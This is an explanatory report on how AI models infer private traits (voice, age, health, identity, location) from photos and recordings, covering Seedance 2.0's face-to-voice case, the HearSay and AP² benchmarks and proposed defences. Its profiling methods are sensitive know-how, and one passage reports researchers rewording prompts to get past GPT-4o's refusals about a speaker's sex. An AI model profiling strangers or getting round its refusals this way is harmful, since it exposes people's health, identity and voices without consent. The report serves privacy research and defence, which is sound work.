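Free-text answers need a judge, often another model, which can be much more accurate than simple text matching. On 185 awkwardly formatted answers, Foo and colleagues' judge agreed with humans 97% of the time, compared with 26% for text matching. Sun and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator on 90% of claims when sorting them into four categories, and on 95% when deciding only whether a claim went too far.

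Even a small error rate in the judge matters when the model's true accuracy is low. If the judge mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, a model that is right 10% of the time will appear to be right 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of the time.

### When the labels are wrong

The human labels can also be wrong. *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open vision-language models with human labels for 67 attributes in 8,000 photos. The labels record whether an attribute, such as age group or a signature, is visible, not its value. Only one person labelled each photo.

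The models rarely missed an attribute that the annotator had marked, but they reported many that the annotator had not. The researchers re-examined 50 disputed photos for each of the five attributes on which the models agreed most with one another. The models were right in 64% of the disputes about age group, so many of their apparent errors were omissions by the annotator. They were right in only 18% of the disputes about gender. They had often reported a gender for statues, dolls and drawings, which the researchers did not count as people.

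The models had agreed with one another almost equally well on both attributes. Hrynenko and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.69 for age group and 0.68 for gender. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since they can make the same mistake about statues.

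When a model helps to label a benchmark, the labels can include its mistakes. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) describes a set of images that GPT helped to annotate. The researchers compared GPT's labels with human ones on only 100 images, with an average F1 score of 0.87. If similar models are tested on these images, a mistake they share with GPT counts as a correct answer.

Other labels measure something different from what their names suggest. In preliminary tests for *The Man Behind the Sound*, audio models scored up to 91% on "personality", but the researchers used recordings labelled by emotion because they had found none labelled by personality. The score therefore reflects whether a model can recognise an angry sentence, for example, not whether it can identify an irritable person.

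In *PrivMark* (2026), a single annotator judged what each image makes visible, not how the people in it identify themselves. These judgments are enough to measure whether a model stops mentioning an attribute, which is the study's purpose, but not to show that the model was right about anyone.

The margin of error depends more on the number of people than on the number of files. Zhang and colleagues used 508 videos from only 58 people. A model that gets someone's age right in one video will probably get it right in that person's other videos. In the worst case, the videos amount to 58 independent tests, and the margin of error around a score of 50% grows from about 4 to 13 percentage points.

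### Rare conditions and false alarms

Even a genuine inference can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 2% of people have a condition, and a model detects it with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the model flags 16 of the 20 who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 16 of the 114 flagged people, about 14%, have it. The model classifies about 90% of the 1,000 people correctly, while labeling everyone healthy would classify 98% correctly.

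Benchmarks can hide this because they usually contain a larger share of people with the condition than the population does. If half the people in a test had the condition, 89% of those flagged by the same model would have it. In the depression recordings that Jouaiti and Ma used, 24% of the people counted as depressed, so the share of flagged people with depression would be 72%. They cite an estimate that 3.8% of the world population has depression, and at that rate the share would be 24%.

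Such a weak inference can still do harm, because people may rely on it even though nobody should. An employer who sees the flag can't tell the 16 from the 98, and a rejected applicant may never learn that there was a flag to dispute. Any harm to these 98 people comes from the model's inaccuracy.

The inference is also more useful for screening a large population than the 14% suggests. People who are flagged are seven times as likely to have the condition as the population average. Someone looking for targets among a million people, say to sell them a fake cure, could cut the list to 114,000 and still reach 80% of those who have the condition. If a second clue of the same strength also flagged someone, the probability would rise from 14% to 57%, provided the two clues' errors were independent. If both clues depended on the same confound, the second would add much less.

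How much a screener gains also depends on what they already know. If the condition mostly affects older people and the model mostly responds to age, someone who has everyone's date of birth learns little from the model's flag. Jayaraman and Evans similarly compared attacks on training data with ordinary imputation. To estimate the risk from screening, researchers would have to measure how much a photo or recording adds to what the screener already knows, because a comparison with chance does not show this.

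## A voice generated from a photograph of a face

On 7 February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, began limited testing of Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video and sound together. Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the video channel MediaStorm, posted a review of it. He had given the model a photograph of himself, and the man in the resulting clip spoke in what sounded like Pan's own voice. According to CGTN, Pan had supplied no recording and no text.

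The model also seemed to reproduce places that were not in the photograph. RealTime Mandarin, a newsletter about Chinese media, reports that Pan's picture showed only the front of MediaStorm's office building, but the camera in the generated video moved round to the back and showed the car park as it really is. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* instead describes a rear view of Pan's body. The Chinese passage that RealTime Mandarin quotes is about the building, so Sixth Tone may have misread it. It is unclear whether Pan uploaded one picture or two. If he was standing in front of his office, the building could have helped the model identify him.

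### What ByteDance restricted

ByteDance responded the same Monday. ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026) quotes a staff member's message to a group of creators, relayed by a blogger, saying that Seedance 2.0 did not, for now, support material showing real people as its main reference. ByteDance's apps Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital double. By the official launch on Thursday, the system blocked uploads of celebrity faces, according to Sixth Tone.

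TechNode wrote that ByteDance had suspended the "feature", but the statement it quotes covers only what users may upload. The statement does not mention any change to what the model can do with a face, and there is no evidence that anyone at ByteDance set out to build a face-to-voice function. The new identity check does not address the model's ability either, because a user who passes it has already provided a recording of their voice.

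The company has published little that helps explain Pan's clip. The introduction to its report on the model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), has a short paragraph on safety that mentions a "structured safety assessment framework" but not faces or voices. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. ECNS, Sixth Tone, TechNode and CGTN all rely on Pan's own demonstration, and none of them describes anyone repeating it with other people's faces. The question also applies to the model's successor, Seedance 2.5, since ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) presents it as building on the same joint architecture.

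### How a picture can shape a sound

Earlier video generators often produced silent clips, and users added sound later. A joint generator produces video and sound together. *Identity as Presence* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes one from Tencent with two linked networks, one for video and one for audio. Press reports describe a similar "dual-branch" design in ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, so the Tencent system is a reasonable guide to how Seedance works in principle, though not in detail.

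During training, encoders compress the pictures of a clip into a set of numbers v₀ and its sound into another set a₀. The training program then mixes each with random noise, v₁ and a₁:

vₜ = (1 − t)v₀ + t·v₁

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁

At t = 0 the clip is clean, and at t = 1 only noise is left. The networks learn to predict the direction from clean data to noise by minimising the average of

‖ûᵛ(vₜ, aₜ, t, cᵛ) − (v₁ − v₀)‖² + λ‖ûᵃ(vₜ, aₜ, t, cᵃ) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

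ûᵛ and ûᵃ are the two predictions, cᵛ and cᵃ are a reference face and a reference voice, and λ sets how much errors in the sound count. Suppose one number in the clean sound is 2 and the noise is −1. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the correct direction, noise minus clean sound, is −3. Going back half that distance gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value. To generate a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and works back in many small steps.

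The audio prediction ûᵃ depends on vₜ as well as aₜ, so the audio network has access to the unfinished picture while it generates the sound. This lets speech match lip movements, but the network can also use anything else in the picture that helps predict the sound, including the speaker's face.

In the Tencent system the user also supplies a reference voice, so the model has little need to derive one from the face. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to three audio clips, but Pan gave it none. A person talking on screen needs a voice, so the model has to generate one, whereas a chatbot can decline to guess someone's age.

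What voice will it choose? The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the correct directions, given everything the network receives. If the model follows those averages back from noise, it produces samples from approximately

P(sound | picture, text)

which is the range of sounds that accompanied such pictures in training. For an unfamiliar face, that range includes the voices of many people who look similar. For a face that appears in thousands of training clips, always with the same voice, it can shrink to that one voice. Inference and recall can thus come out of the same training objective, and a developer need not have aimed for either.

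Preparing the data can strengthen the second effect. Chen and colleagues use software to track each person in a video, separate the speech and keep only the pairs in which lips and sound match. They then group clips of the same person by face and compare the voices to remove dubbed material. This is meant to teach the model a person's appearance and voice across clips, without copying any single clip. If ByteDance processed MediaStorm's videos in a similar way, Pan would have supplied many matched pairs.

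### Inferred or remembered

Sex, age and weight affect both a person's face and the organs that produce speech. If Seedance 2.0 inferred Pan's voice from signs of these in his photograph, it should do about equally well for a stranger who has never been online. The voice should suit a man of his age and build, but the model would have no basis for reproducing his personal habits of speech. If the model instead reproduced his voice from training data, the match should be much closer for people with a lot of public video than for everyone else, and it should extend to traits that anatomy does not determine, such as pace and phrasing.

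According to RealTime Mandarin's account, the clip had the same speaking style and facial expressions as well as the same voice. That favours recall as the explanation, although nobody has published a measurement of how similar the voices were.

The car park is better evidence. A face contains no information about what is behind an office building, except by way of whose face it is. The front of a building doesn't settle the matter either. The Chinese commentary that RealTime Mandarin quotes takes the shot as a sign that the model understands physical space, but understanding space would only help it to invent a *plausible* car park. To show the real one, the model needs to have met footage of the place, or to be lucky. (If Sixth Tone is right and the rear view was of Pan himself, that part of the evidence is weaker, since hair and clothing seen from the front go a long way towards predicting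 a man's back.)

Pan drew the same conclusion, and ECNS quotes him as saying that the result "essentially confirms" extensive training on his company's videos. This is slightly too strong, because other people may have filmed the building, and a model that can reproduce a building may not be able to reproduce a voice. Still, MediaStorm's footage would contain both, and Pan is a well-known presenter, so a model that learned the building from that footage could easily have learned his voice too.

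### How far a face predicts a voice

The case for recall also depends on how accurately a model can infer a voice from a face. If faces reveal voices almost completely, inference alone could explain Pan's clip.

People can match faces to voices to some extent. Shi and colleagues, whose Vclip system produces voices for portraits, cite 2016 experiments by Harriet Smith and others in which people did this with still photographs. Shi and colleagues also asked listeners to rate from 1 to 4 how well a face and a voice went together. Real voices scored 3.46 with the right face and 1.96 with a randomly chosen one. Some of that gap probably comes from random pairs that joined a man's face to a woman's voice.

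Computer systems have improved at the same task since 2018, when Learnable PINs trained a network to link faces with speech. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a system scores a matching face and voice higher than a mismatched pair. Random guessing would give 50%. On a test set of celebrity videos, Shi and colleagues report an AUC of about 85% for Learnable PINs, 89.4% for a later system called Self-Lifting and 89.6% for Vclip.

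Those figures sound as if a face nearly gives the voice away, but a system could reach them with very coarse information. Imagine one that sorts people perfectly into k equally common groups, such as younger women or older men, and can tell nothing else about them. A mismatched pair drawn at random falls into two different groups with probability 1 − 1/k, and then the matching pair wins. Otherwise the two tie, and the matching pair wins half the time:

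AUC = (1 − 1/k) + ½ · 1/k = 1 − 1/(2k)

A system that could only sort people into two groups by sex would score 75%. One that could only sort them into five groups would score 90%, slightly more than the best published system, but would pick the right voice out of 100 only 5% of the time. Vclip may well use finer cues less reliably, and the test set may not pair people at random, but a score near 90% is no evidence that a system can single out an individual's voice.

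Vclip creates 5,000 artificial voices, scores each against the face and keeps the best ten. For a more direct measurement, Shi and colleagues compared the results for 500 faces with each person's real voice. They used the cosine similarity between the vectors that a speaker-recognition network computes for the voices, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

| How the voice was produced | Similarity to the real voice |
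|---|---|
| Artificial voices without regard to the face | 0.131 |
| The best matches for the face | 0.254 |
| A clone made from a recording of the person | 0.588 |

The voices generated from faces were about 27% of the way from an arbitrary voice to a clone of the real one. Shi and colleagues conclude that these voices are far from predicting the real one, and they consider such a prediction "essentially intractable" because several voices suit one face equally well. Speech2Face shows a similar limit in the other direction, producing average-looking portraits from voices.

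However, listeners rated Vclip's voices 3.26 for fitting the face, almost as high as clones of the person's real voice (3.33). A voice can therefore sound right for a face while being quite unlike the person's own. Viewers who had never heard Pan could easily have accepted any suitable male voice as his. This is a weak explanation of Pan's own reaction, because he and his regular viewers know how he sounds on video, but it is a good reason not to rely on impressions in further tests.

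Vclip is also a small system. Shi and colleagues trained each version on a single graphics processor, and their speech generator had learned from recordings of people reading aloud, which have little of the variety in language and ethnicity found in online video. A large joint generator might infer more from a face, so the 27% is best read as a lower bound on what a face reveals. But a model would have to do far better than that to produce a near-copy of a stranger's voice, and memory is still needed to explain the car park. Recall is therefore the more likely explanation of Pan's clip, perhaps with some inference.

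### A test that would decide it

Researchers could settle the question with 200 volunteers. Half would be public figures with many hours of video online, and half would be private people who have never posted a recording of themselves. Choosing people who aren't famous would not be enough, because ByteDance runs video platforms where ordinary users talk to the camera.

The researchers would photograph each volunteer against a plain wall, so that no office or logo in the background could identify them. They would use a new account to give the model the photograph and a fixed sentence to speak. A speaker-recognition program would then compare the generated voice with the real voices of the volunteer and 99 other people of the same sex and similar age and accent, and rank all 100 by similarity. If the face provides no information beyond those three traits, the volunteer's voice will rank first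 1% of the time, and its average rank will be 50.5.

| Own voice ranked first: public people | Private people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | About 1% | Recall |
| Above 1% | Above 1%, at a similar rate | Inference |
| Often | Above 1%, but less often | Both |
| About 1% | About 1% | Neither, beyond sex, age and accent |

A hundred people per group are enough to detect a large effect, because four or more first places in one group would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The average rank is more sensitive to a small effect, since an average below about 45 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

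Presenters feature heavily in online video, so a model may give everybody a smooth presenter's voice. This would bias the comparison, because that voice would resemble the public volunteers' voices more than the private volunteers' even if the model had never encountered any of them. The 99 other voices in a presenter's line-up should therefore also belong to presenters, with recordings of similar quality. It would also help to record how many hours of video exist of each public volunteer, since ranks should improve with more footage if the model is recalling voices, but not if it is inferring them from faces.

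The researchers would also need to estimate the best score the model could achieve. They could give it a real recording of each volunteer along with the photograph and repeat the ranking. If the right voice came first only 70% of the time with the recording, a result of 60% from the photograph alone would be close to the best the model can do.

ByteDance could run this test internally. Outsiders would find it difficult, because the company's apps now block photographs of real people or ask for a recording of the voice first. They could test other joint generators, but recall depends on whose videos each developer trained on, so finding it in one model would not show that another model does the same.

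### What depends on the answer for the person pictured

If the model recalls voices, the risk falls mainly on people who have published a lot of recordings. Anyone could already clone a podcaster's voice from an episode, but they had to know who she was and find the episode. With a model that recalls her voice, a stranger who photographs her on a train could generate any sentence in that voice without learning her name or finding a recording. Developers could, for example, leave her recordings out of the training data or block her face. ByteDance's filter blocks celebrities' faces, but such a filter protects only the people it recognises, and many podcasters are not celebrities.

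If the model infers voices, anyone with a photograph is exposed, including people who have taken care never to publish a recording. The voice would be less accurate but, going by Vclip's ratings, could still convince people who do not know them. It could also reflect a stereotype, such as a foreign accent assigned because of someone's ethnicity. Leaving a person's data out of training would not prevent this, because the model would have learned the connection from other people's faces and voices. A presenter can ask a company which of her videos it used, but when a model has only inferred someone's voice, the company may have no recording to disclose or delete.

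## Age, health and identity from a recorded voice

HearSay, a benchmark from January 2026, tests what general audio models can tell about a person from a recording of their voice. Wang and colleagues assembled 22,064 clips, mainly from public lecture videos, and labelled them for eight traits. They used a program to extract facts about each speaker from official biographies, discarded any that were inferred rather than stated, and checked the rest by hand. Weight and health change over time, so they took those labels from existing research collections. They added celebrity recordings with known ages.

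Each of 13 models received an audio clip and had to infer one trait from the sound of the voice while ignoring the words. A judge model then compared the answer with the label.

| Trait | Possible values | Chance level if all are equally common | Average of nine open models | Best of 13 models | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 50% | 93% | 96% | 12 |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 43% | 49.6% | 0 |
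| Income | 3 | 33% | 26% | 61% | 4 |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33% | 27% | 47% | 3 |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 31% | 50% | 7 |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 15% | 58% | 1 |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25% | 44% | 6 |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 26% | 54% | 10 |

Most of the models recognise a speaker's sex, as nearly any human listener can. Their success with accent is more interesting. The open models average 26% with seven accents to choose from, which is almost twice the chance level, while the same score for three income bands is below chance. In several of the examples that HearSay prints, the speakers also seem to be reading a stock passage that linguists use to compare accents, so the words themselves would reveal nothing about the speaker.

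### Reading the scores

On health, none of the 13 models beat chance (50%), even when refusals are excluded. The clips contain no speech, only coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds from *Vocalsound* (Gong, Yu and Glass, 2022), a collection crowdsourced from 3,365 people. It has six kinds of sound and about six recordings per person, so volunteers presumably recorded every kind, including coughs, whether or not they were ill. In one of HearSay's examples, a model decides that someone is ill because of a "deep, low-pitched sigh", and happens to be right. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), summarising what appears to be HearSay, wrongly includes health conditions among the sensitive facts that models recover "with high accuracy".

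Some scores are too low to be explained by poor guessing. Kimi-Audio answered 94% of the questions about income but got only 2% of all the income questions right, while picking one of the three income bands at random should give about 33%. The most likely reason is that the prompt did not list the bands, so many answers matched none of them. If so, the scores partly measure whether a model uses the same categories as the labels. The GPT-4o audio model refused 63% of the questions about the speaker's sex and got only 12% of the rest right, probably because many of those answers were evasive but did not count as refusals.

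The matching could also be lenient. In two of the examples of successful age inference, the speakers were a "senior adult" and an "elderly" person, and the model answered 50–60 both times.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash is alone in doing well on education, but its 61% on income is less exceptional than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46% of those questions and was right on 64% of the rest. A third model, MERaLION, scored 52% on income, and Wang and colleagues observe that its answers were distributed almost exactly as they were when it heard nothing. Suppose it really ignored the recordings and gave answer c with probability q(c). If p(c) is the share of speakers in band c, its expected accuracy is

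Σ q(c) · p(c) ≤ max p(c)

If MERaLION ignored the sound, its 52% score for income would require at least about half the speakers to be in the same income band. The baseline would then be near 52%, only nine points below Qwen3-Omni-Flash's score. HearSay describes its categories as well balanced, so either they are less balanced than described or MERaLION did use the sound.

The education score may also partly reflect the setting of the recording, not just the speaker's voice. One model's explanation of why a speaker must have a doctorate included the "formal, academic setting" of the speech.

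### Checking that the voice did the work

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with transcripts, and the scores fell below chance. A model with no information should still score at chance if it picks from the right list, so the lower scores suggest refusals or answers that fit no category. The words may therefore reveal more than the control indicates. In another printed example, a model cited the speaker's vocabulary and sentence structure to justify the answer "middle class", despite the instruction to ignore them.

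The second control uses the blind prior. The researchers compared how often each model gave its most common answer to empty audio with how often it gave that same answer to real recordings. Where the share dropped sharply, as it did for Qwen3-Omni-Flash, they conclude that acoustic evidence had corrected the model's bias. The drop shows that the sound changed the answers, but not that it improved them, because a model that responded to each voice at random would also pass this test.

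HearSay also concludes that step-by-step reasoning increases the risk. It reports that reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 7.0% on education, 10.8% on income and 22.1% on accent, while Kimi-Audio lost 13.7% on income and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5% on weight. These losses cannot be percentage points subtracted from the main results, where Kimi-Audio scored only 2% on income and Qwen2.5-Omni 19% on weight. The paper also calls the accent gain a 4.5-fold improvement, which would require a starting score of about 6%, but the main results give 28%. The reported sizes are therefore unusable, though the direction may be right for some models. *The Man Behind the Sound*, by a different group of Wang and colleagues, includes a small test of four older audio models in which asking for the reasoning mostly lowered accuracy. For instance, Qwen2-Audio correctly labelled a speaker Scottish when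 asked only for the accent, but American when also asked for an explanation.

### Background sounds and invented people

That second group built a benchmark called AP², which includes the sounds around a person as well as the voice. Its twelve traits are all of HearSay's except weight, plus occupation, habits, personality, social preferences and marital status.

AP² contains 80 composite people and 40 television characters. To make the composites, three experts searched public sound collections for clips typical of traits such as a certain job or income. The researchers then assigned these clips at random to speakers from a public speech collection and used voice conversion to make each set sound like one person. The characters come from six American dramas newer than most of the models, and experts who had watched the whole series labelled them.

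In both halves, the answers counted as correct depend partly on convention. A rich character on television sounds the way writers and actors expect viewers to imagine a rich person, and a composite person's income is an expert's judgment of what the clip suggested. A high score shows that models' answers match these expectations, which may not hold for real people.

The researchers also built Gifts, a system that pairs an audio model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) with a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to combine the former's better audio perception with the latter's better reasoning. The language model reads a description and transcript of the clip and suggests what to listen for. After the audio model makes an inference, the language model writes true-or-false questions about clues that should be present if it is correct, and the audio model answers them. If the answers do not support the inference,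 the audio model tries once more with its first inference ruled out. Finally, the language model combines the results from all of a person's clips.

Gifts averaged 86.7 points out of 100 on the composite people, compared with 76.9 for Gemini alone and 68–70 for four language models that received only descriptions and transcripts. Its largest lead over Gemini was on marital status, where it scored 96 to Gemini's 66. Removing the true-or-false questions lowered Gifts' average to 79.5, a larger drop than removing any other step caused.

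These points are not percentages of correct answers, because AP² gives partial credit. For social stratum, with five levels from lower to upper class, the score depends on how far the answer is from the truth. If it falls in proportion to the distance and all levels are equally common, a program that always answers "middle class" is off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 levels, or 1.2 on average, and scores

1 − 1.2/4 = 70%

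Gifts scored 89 on this trait, perhaps 19 points more than always giving the same answer would. More than 90% of the models' wrong answers about income and social stratum placed the person too high.

Fifty participants profiled three of the composite people and averaged 67 points in about 35 minutes, compared with 90 points in eight minutes for Gifts. The participants were always right about sex, and age, income and social stratum were among their next-best results. They lost the most points on accent, habits, personality and social preferences. None of them was a native English speaker, which probably explains their score of 31 for accent. Three profiles are too few to establish that models outperform people in general. The time saved matters more for someone who wants to profile thousands of recordings.

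*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* describes newer work in which models combined background noise with the speaker's language to infer where a recording was made. This could expose people who never mention their location.

### What illness does to speech

General systems seem to have caught up with specialised ones at inferring age and accent. On scenes from two of the dramas, Gifts scored 92.5 for age and 98.5 for accent, compared with 87.4 and 90.9 for models trained for those tasks. Illness is harder to infer, partly because different illnesses affect speech differently.

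*SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) sorts conditions by the stage of speaking they disturb. Depression affects what people want to say and how much they elaborate, and may make speech slower, flatter and shorter. Alzheimer's disease and aphasia (a language disorder, often after a stroke) make it harder to find and arrange words. Parkinson's disease affects the muscles that produce speech, so the voice becomes quieter and more monotonous and the consonants less precise. Infections and growths on the vocal folds affect the airflow or the source of the sound.

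To measure how well signs of health conditions show up in the output of 12 audio encoders, Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that output, using 12 data sets and 27 tasks. Dysarthria was comparatively easy to detect, while depression and COVID-19 were hard. No encoder worked reliably across all conditions. Many published detectors do well only on the recordings they were developed with, and very few have reached clinics. In one large COVID-19 collection, the official split put recordings of the same people in both the training and the test data. A detector can then recognise the person instead of the illness, so Bhalla and colleagues replaced the split.

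Parkinson's disease detectors are similarly unreliable when applied to a new language. According to *Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Severity Assessment Using Pre-trained Speech Embeddings* (2026), systems given no examples from the new data set misclassified most mild and severe cases, and sometimes classified severe cases as healthy. Providing a few examples improved the results considerably.

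General models that failed on HearSay's coughs and sighs were attempting a task that is also difficult for specialised models. *StethoLM* (2026), an audio language model for heart and lung sounds, detected COVID-19 with 63.5% accuracy from coughs and 69.6% from breathing out. It reached 89.4% for chronic obstructive lung disease, but from lung sounds, which a phone call does not transmit.

A person's words can reveal more about depression than their voice. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) analysed transcripts of ordinary visits to primary-care doctors. Conversations with depressed patients contained more words like "I" and "me", more sadness and less positive language. The doctors also used "I" more often with these patients. The researchers found 54 features that differed between visits with depressed patients and other visits when they analysed both speakers, compared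 with 20 when they analysed only the patients. Passing on only a transcript would therefore not hide depression, and deleting the patient's words might not hide it either.

### General models against purpose-built detectors

*Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Giri, Pang and Kawahara, 2026) tested four general speech models on Spanish, German and Czech recordings of patients and healthy people. When asked directly whether a speaker had Parkinson's disease, the models scored between 46% and 58% in balanced accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding written descriptions of measurable signs, such as an unsteady pitch, did not consistently help.

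They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors. With Qwen2-Audio's encoder, it scored a patient's recording higher than a healthy person's 91% of the time when the training data included all three languages. Established speech encoders used for comparison reached 79–81%. The general model had therefore kept more signs of the disease than the encoders researchers commonly use for such detectors, but its answers barely reflected them. Performance usually dropped where the vectors passed from the encoder into the language model.

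The 91% is slightly inflated, because Giri and colleagues chose the network layer that scored best on the test data. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the score for the three languages together only to 90%, but the score on Spanish for a classifier trained only on German and Czech fell from 83% to 70%. The speakers were also doing clinical exercises, such as holding a vowel or repeating syllables quickly, which bring out the symptoms better than conversation.

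All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would answer. But anyone with labelled recordings of patients can attach a classifier to an open-weight model, whatever the model itself answers.

Gifts' score of 98 points for health on AP² does not necessarily contradict this. Naming the right level of severity earns half the credit, and some of the patients' recordings came from a collection of interviews about psychological distress, where the conversation itself can reveal the problem. In the group's preliminary test, which drew on the same collections, every speaker had one of six diseases, so the models had to tell the diseases apart but never had to recognise a healthy person.

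Screening the public would be harder still, because few people have any given condition. *VocalAgent* (2025) adapts a language model to diagnose voice disorders such as vocal fold nodules and paralysis, but patients make up 49% to 72% of the recordings or speakers in the datasets it uses.

### Putting a name to a voice

He et al. tested whether GPT-4o could name 12 public figures from recordings of their voices. They took 150 clips of each person, each five to fifteen seconds long, from videos published after the model's training data ended. They first gave the model only the transcripts and removed every clip whose wording revealed the speaker. This removed 119 of Donald Trump's 150 clips, so disguising his voice would have done little to conceal his identity.

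On the remaining clips that it agreed to answer, the model identified Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time and Barack Obama 64%. It identified Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, 70% of the time and Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, 32%. The poet Ocean Vuong came last at 11.5%. Fame alone does not explain this order. Sanderson's videos are largely his own narration, which may have given the model cleaner examples of his voice.

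The recordings were new, so GPT-4o could not have memorized them. It must have learned during training which voice belongs to which name, so it recalled the name rather than inferring it. It could not name a stranger whose voice never appeared with a name in its training data. It is less certain whether it could name someone with a small podcast.

The researchers raised the scores by asking each question with five different prompts, taking the majority answer, and settling ties in favour of the correct name. They also allowed clips from the same video to overlap, so 130 clips of one person provide less evidence than 130 separate recordings. But there was no list of names to choose from, so even the 11.5% for Vuong is far above chance. Most attempts to identify him still failed, and some may have attributed his voice to someone else.

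Attributes inferred from a voice can narrow down who is speaking, even without a name. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) used purpose-built classifiers to infer sex, age, accent and profession, and counted how many speakers in its collection shared each combination. The true attributes made 38.9% of the speakers unique and the inferred ones 31.9%, so mistakes in the inferences gave little protection. A wrong profile can still be unique, and it can link several recordings of one person if the system makes the same mistake every time. In a larger population, a far smaller share of people would be unique on these four traits.

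### Different voices, different treatment

In a small experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o heard the same sentence in different voices and recommended 13 of 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of 23 female voices (35%) for promotion. If sex made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. For a job selling make-up, the figures were 45% for men and 26% for women. When the model had to choose between carpentry and housekeeping for a speaker, the results for men and women were nearly the same, and it judged all 43 voices confident.

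GPT-4o refused every plain question about a speaker's sex or ethnicity. Researchers often avoided the refusals by using other wording, and the model then identified the speaker's sex correctly more than 90% of the time. In one hiring task, its output matched the speaker's sex for 42 of the 43 voices, although the output did not mention sex.

The model's accuracy on ethnicity varied far more between groups. Among the clips it answered, it was right for 91% of those of Black speakers, 62% of those of white speakers, 7% of those of Asian speakers and none of those from three other groups. Each group had only ten clips, each tested with three prompts. The 91% would also mean little if the model often labelled other speakers as Black, and the per-group accuracies don't show how often it did.

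To test emotion recognition, the researchers used 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry tone. They instructed GPT-4o to refuse if the setting was a workplace, which it was in every test. The model always refused when given a transcript, but only 43% of the time when given the audio. Among the clips it answered, it recognised 85% of the happy ones and 48% of the angry ones, an average of 66%, compared with 50% for chance. Emotion is a passing state rather than a lasting attribute, but the difference in refusals matters because an instruction that works for text may fail when the same words are spoken.

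### Instructions, false examples and noise

As a simple defence, Wang and colleagues gave six of HearSay's models a short note asking them to respect privacy and avoid "speculative inferences" about sensitive attributes. The average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income, from 5% to 58% for education and from 15% to 44% for health. For accent it reached only 14%, and for sex it stayed below 1%.

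The privacy note may explain part of this pattern. A model that recognises a speaker's sex 95% of the time is hardly speculating, so it can answer without disobeying the note. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers added the note and changed the models' assigned role from expert voice profiler to helpful assistant at the same time. Dropping the expert role could have increased refusals even without the note.

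Such a note protects people only if whoever controls the prompt wants to protect them. A company could add it to its voice assistant, but someone running an open-weight model to profile strangers would leave it out. It also doesn't stop a voice from silently influencing a decision. He and colleagues therefore recommend giving a language model no more of the sound than its task requires.

Wang and colleagues, who made AP², tested a defence that confuses the model. They gave it recordings of ten people with the attributes shuffled, so that the examples taught it false connections between sounds and traits. On the composite people, Gifts' average score fell from 87 to 58. A provider would have to insert these examples into every conversation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how this would affect answers that users legitimately want, such as feedback on their pronunciation.

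Their other defence adds noise to the recording, built from vowels and consonants so that software cannot easily filter it out. The noise lowered the score of Gifts to 46 on the composite people and 44 on the television characters. It is also meant to stop human listeners from understanding the recording, so this defence suits someone worried about a hidden microphone but not someone recording for an audience.

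Neither defence helps people who appear in someone else's recording. A person talking at the next table, for example, has no prompt to edit and may not know that anyone is recording. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* cites SH-Bench, which tests whether models can attend to one speaker and disregard the others. In that test, models with strong audio comprehension did not necessarily protect bystanders.

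## Location from photographs

Phones can store a photograph's coordinates in its file, so researchers remove this metadata before testing whether models can locate photos. Without it, the best model in a test that Anthropic published in September 2026 placed almost a quarter of 6,000 Flickr photos within a kilometre of the right spot. In other tests, the best model's share ranges from under 20% to 61%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of photos.

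### From clue to coordinates

Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu worked out where a photo of a country road was taken. Casapu won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The flat, wide signposts could have been from most of Spain, but that design is uncommon in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

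Casapu and two other top players wrote 800 explanations of this kind for the benchmark *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026). They cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by plants and buildings. A vision-language model can use the same evidence without going through it in order, because its vectors can encode the roof, the trees and the signposts at once. Its training data may also have included other photos of the same road or square, in which case it can recognise the whole scene.

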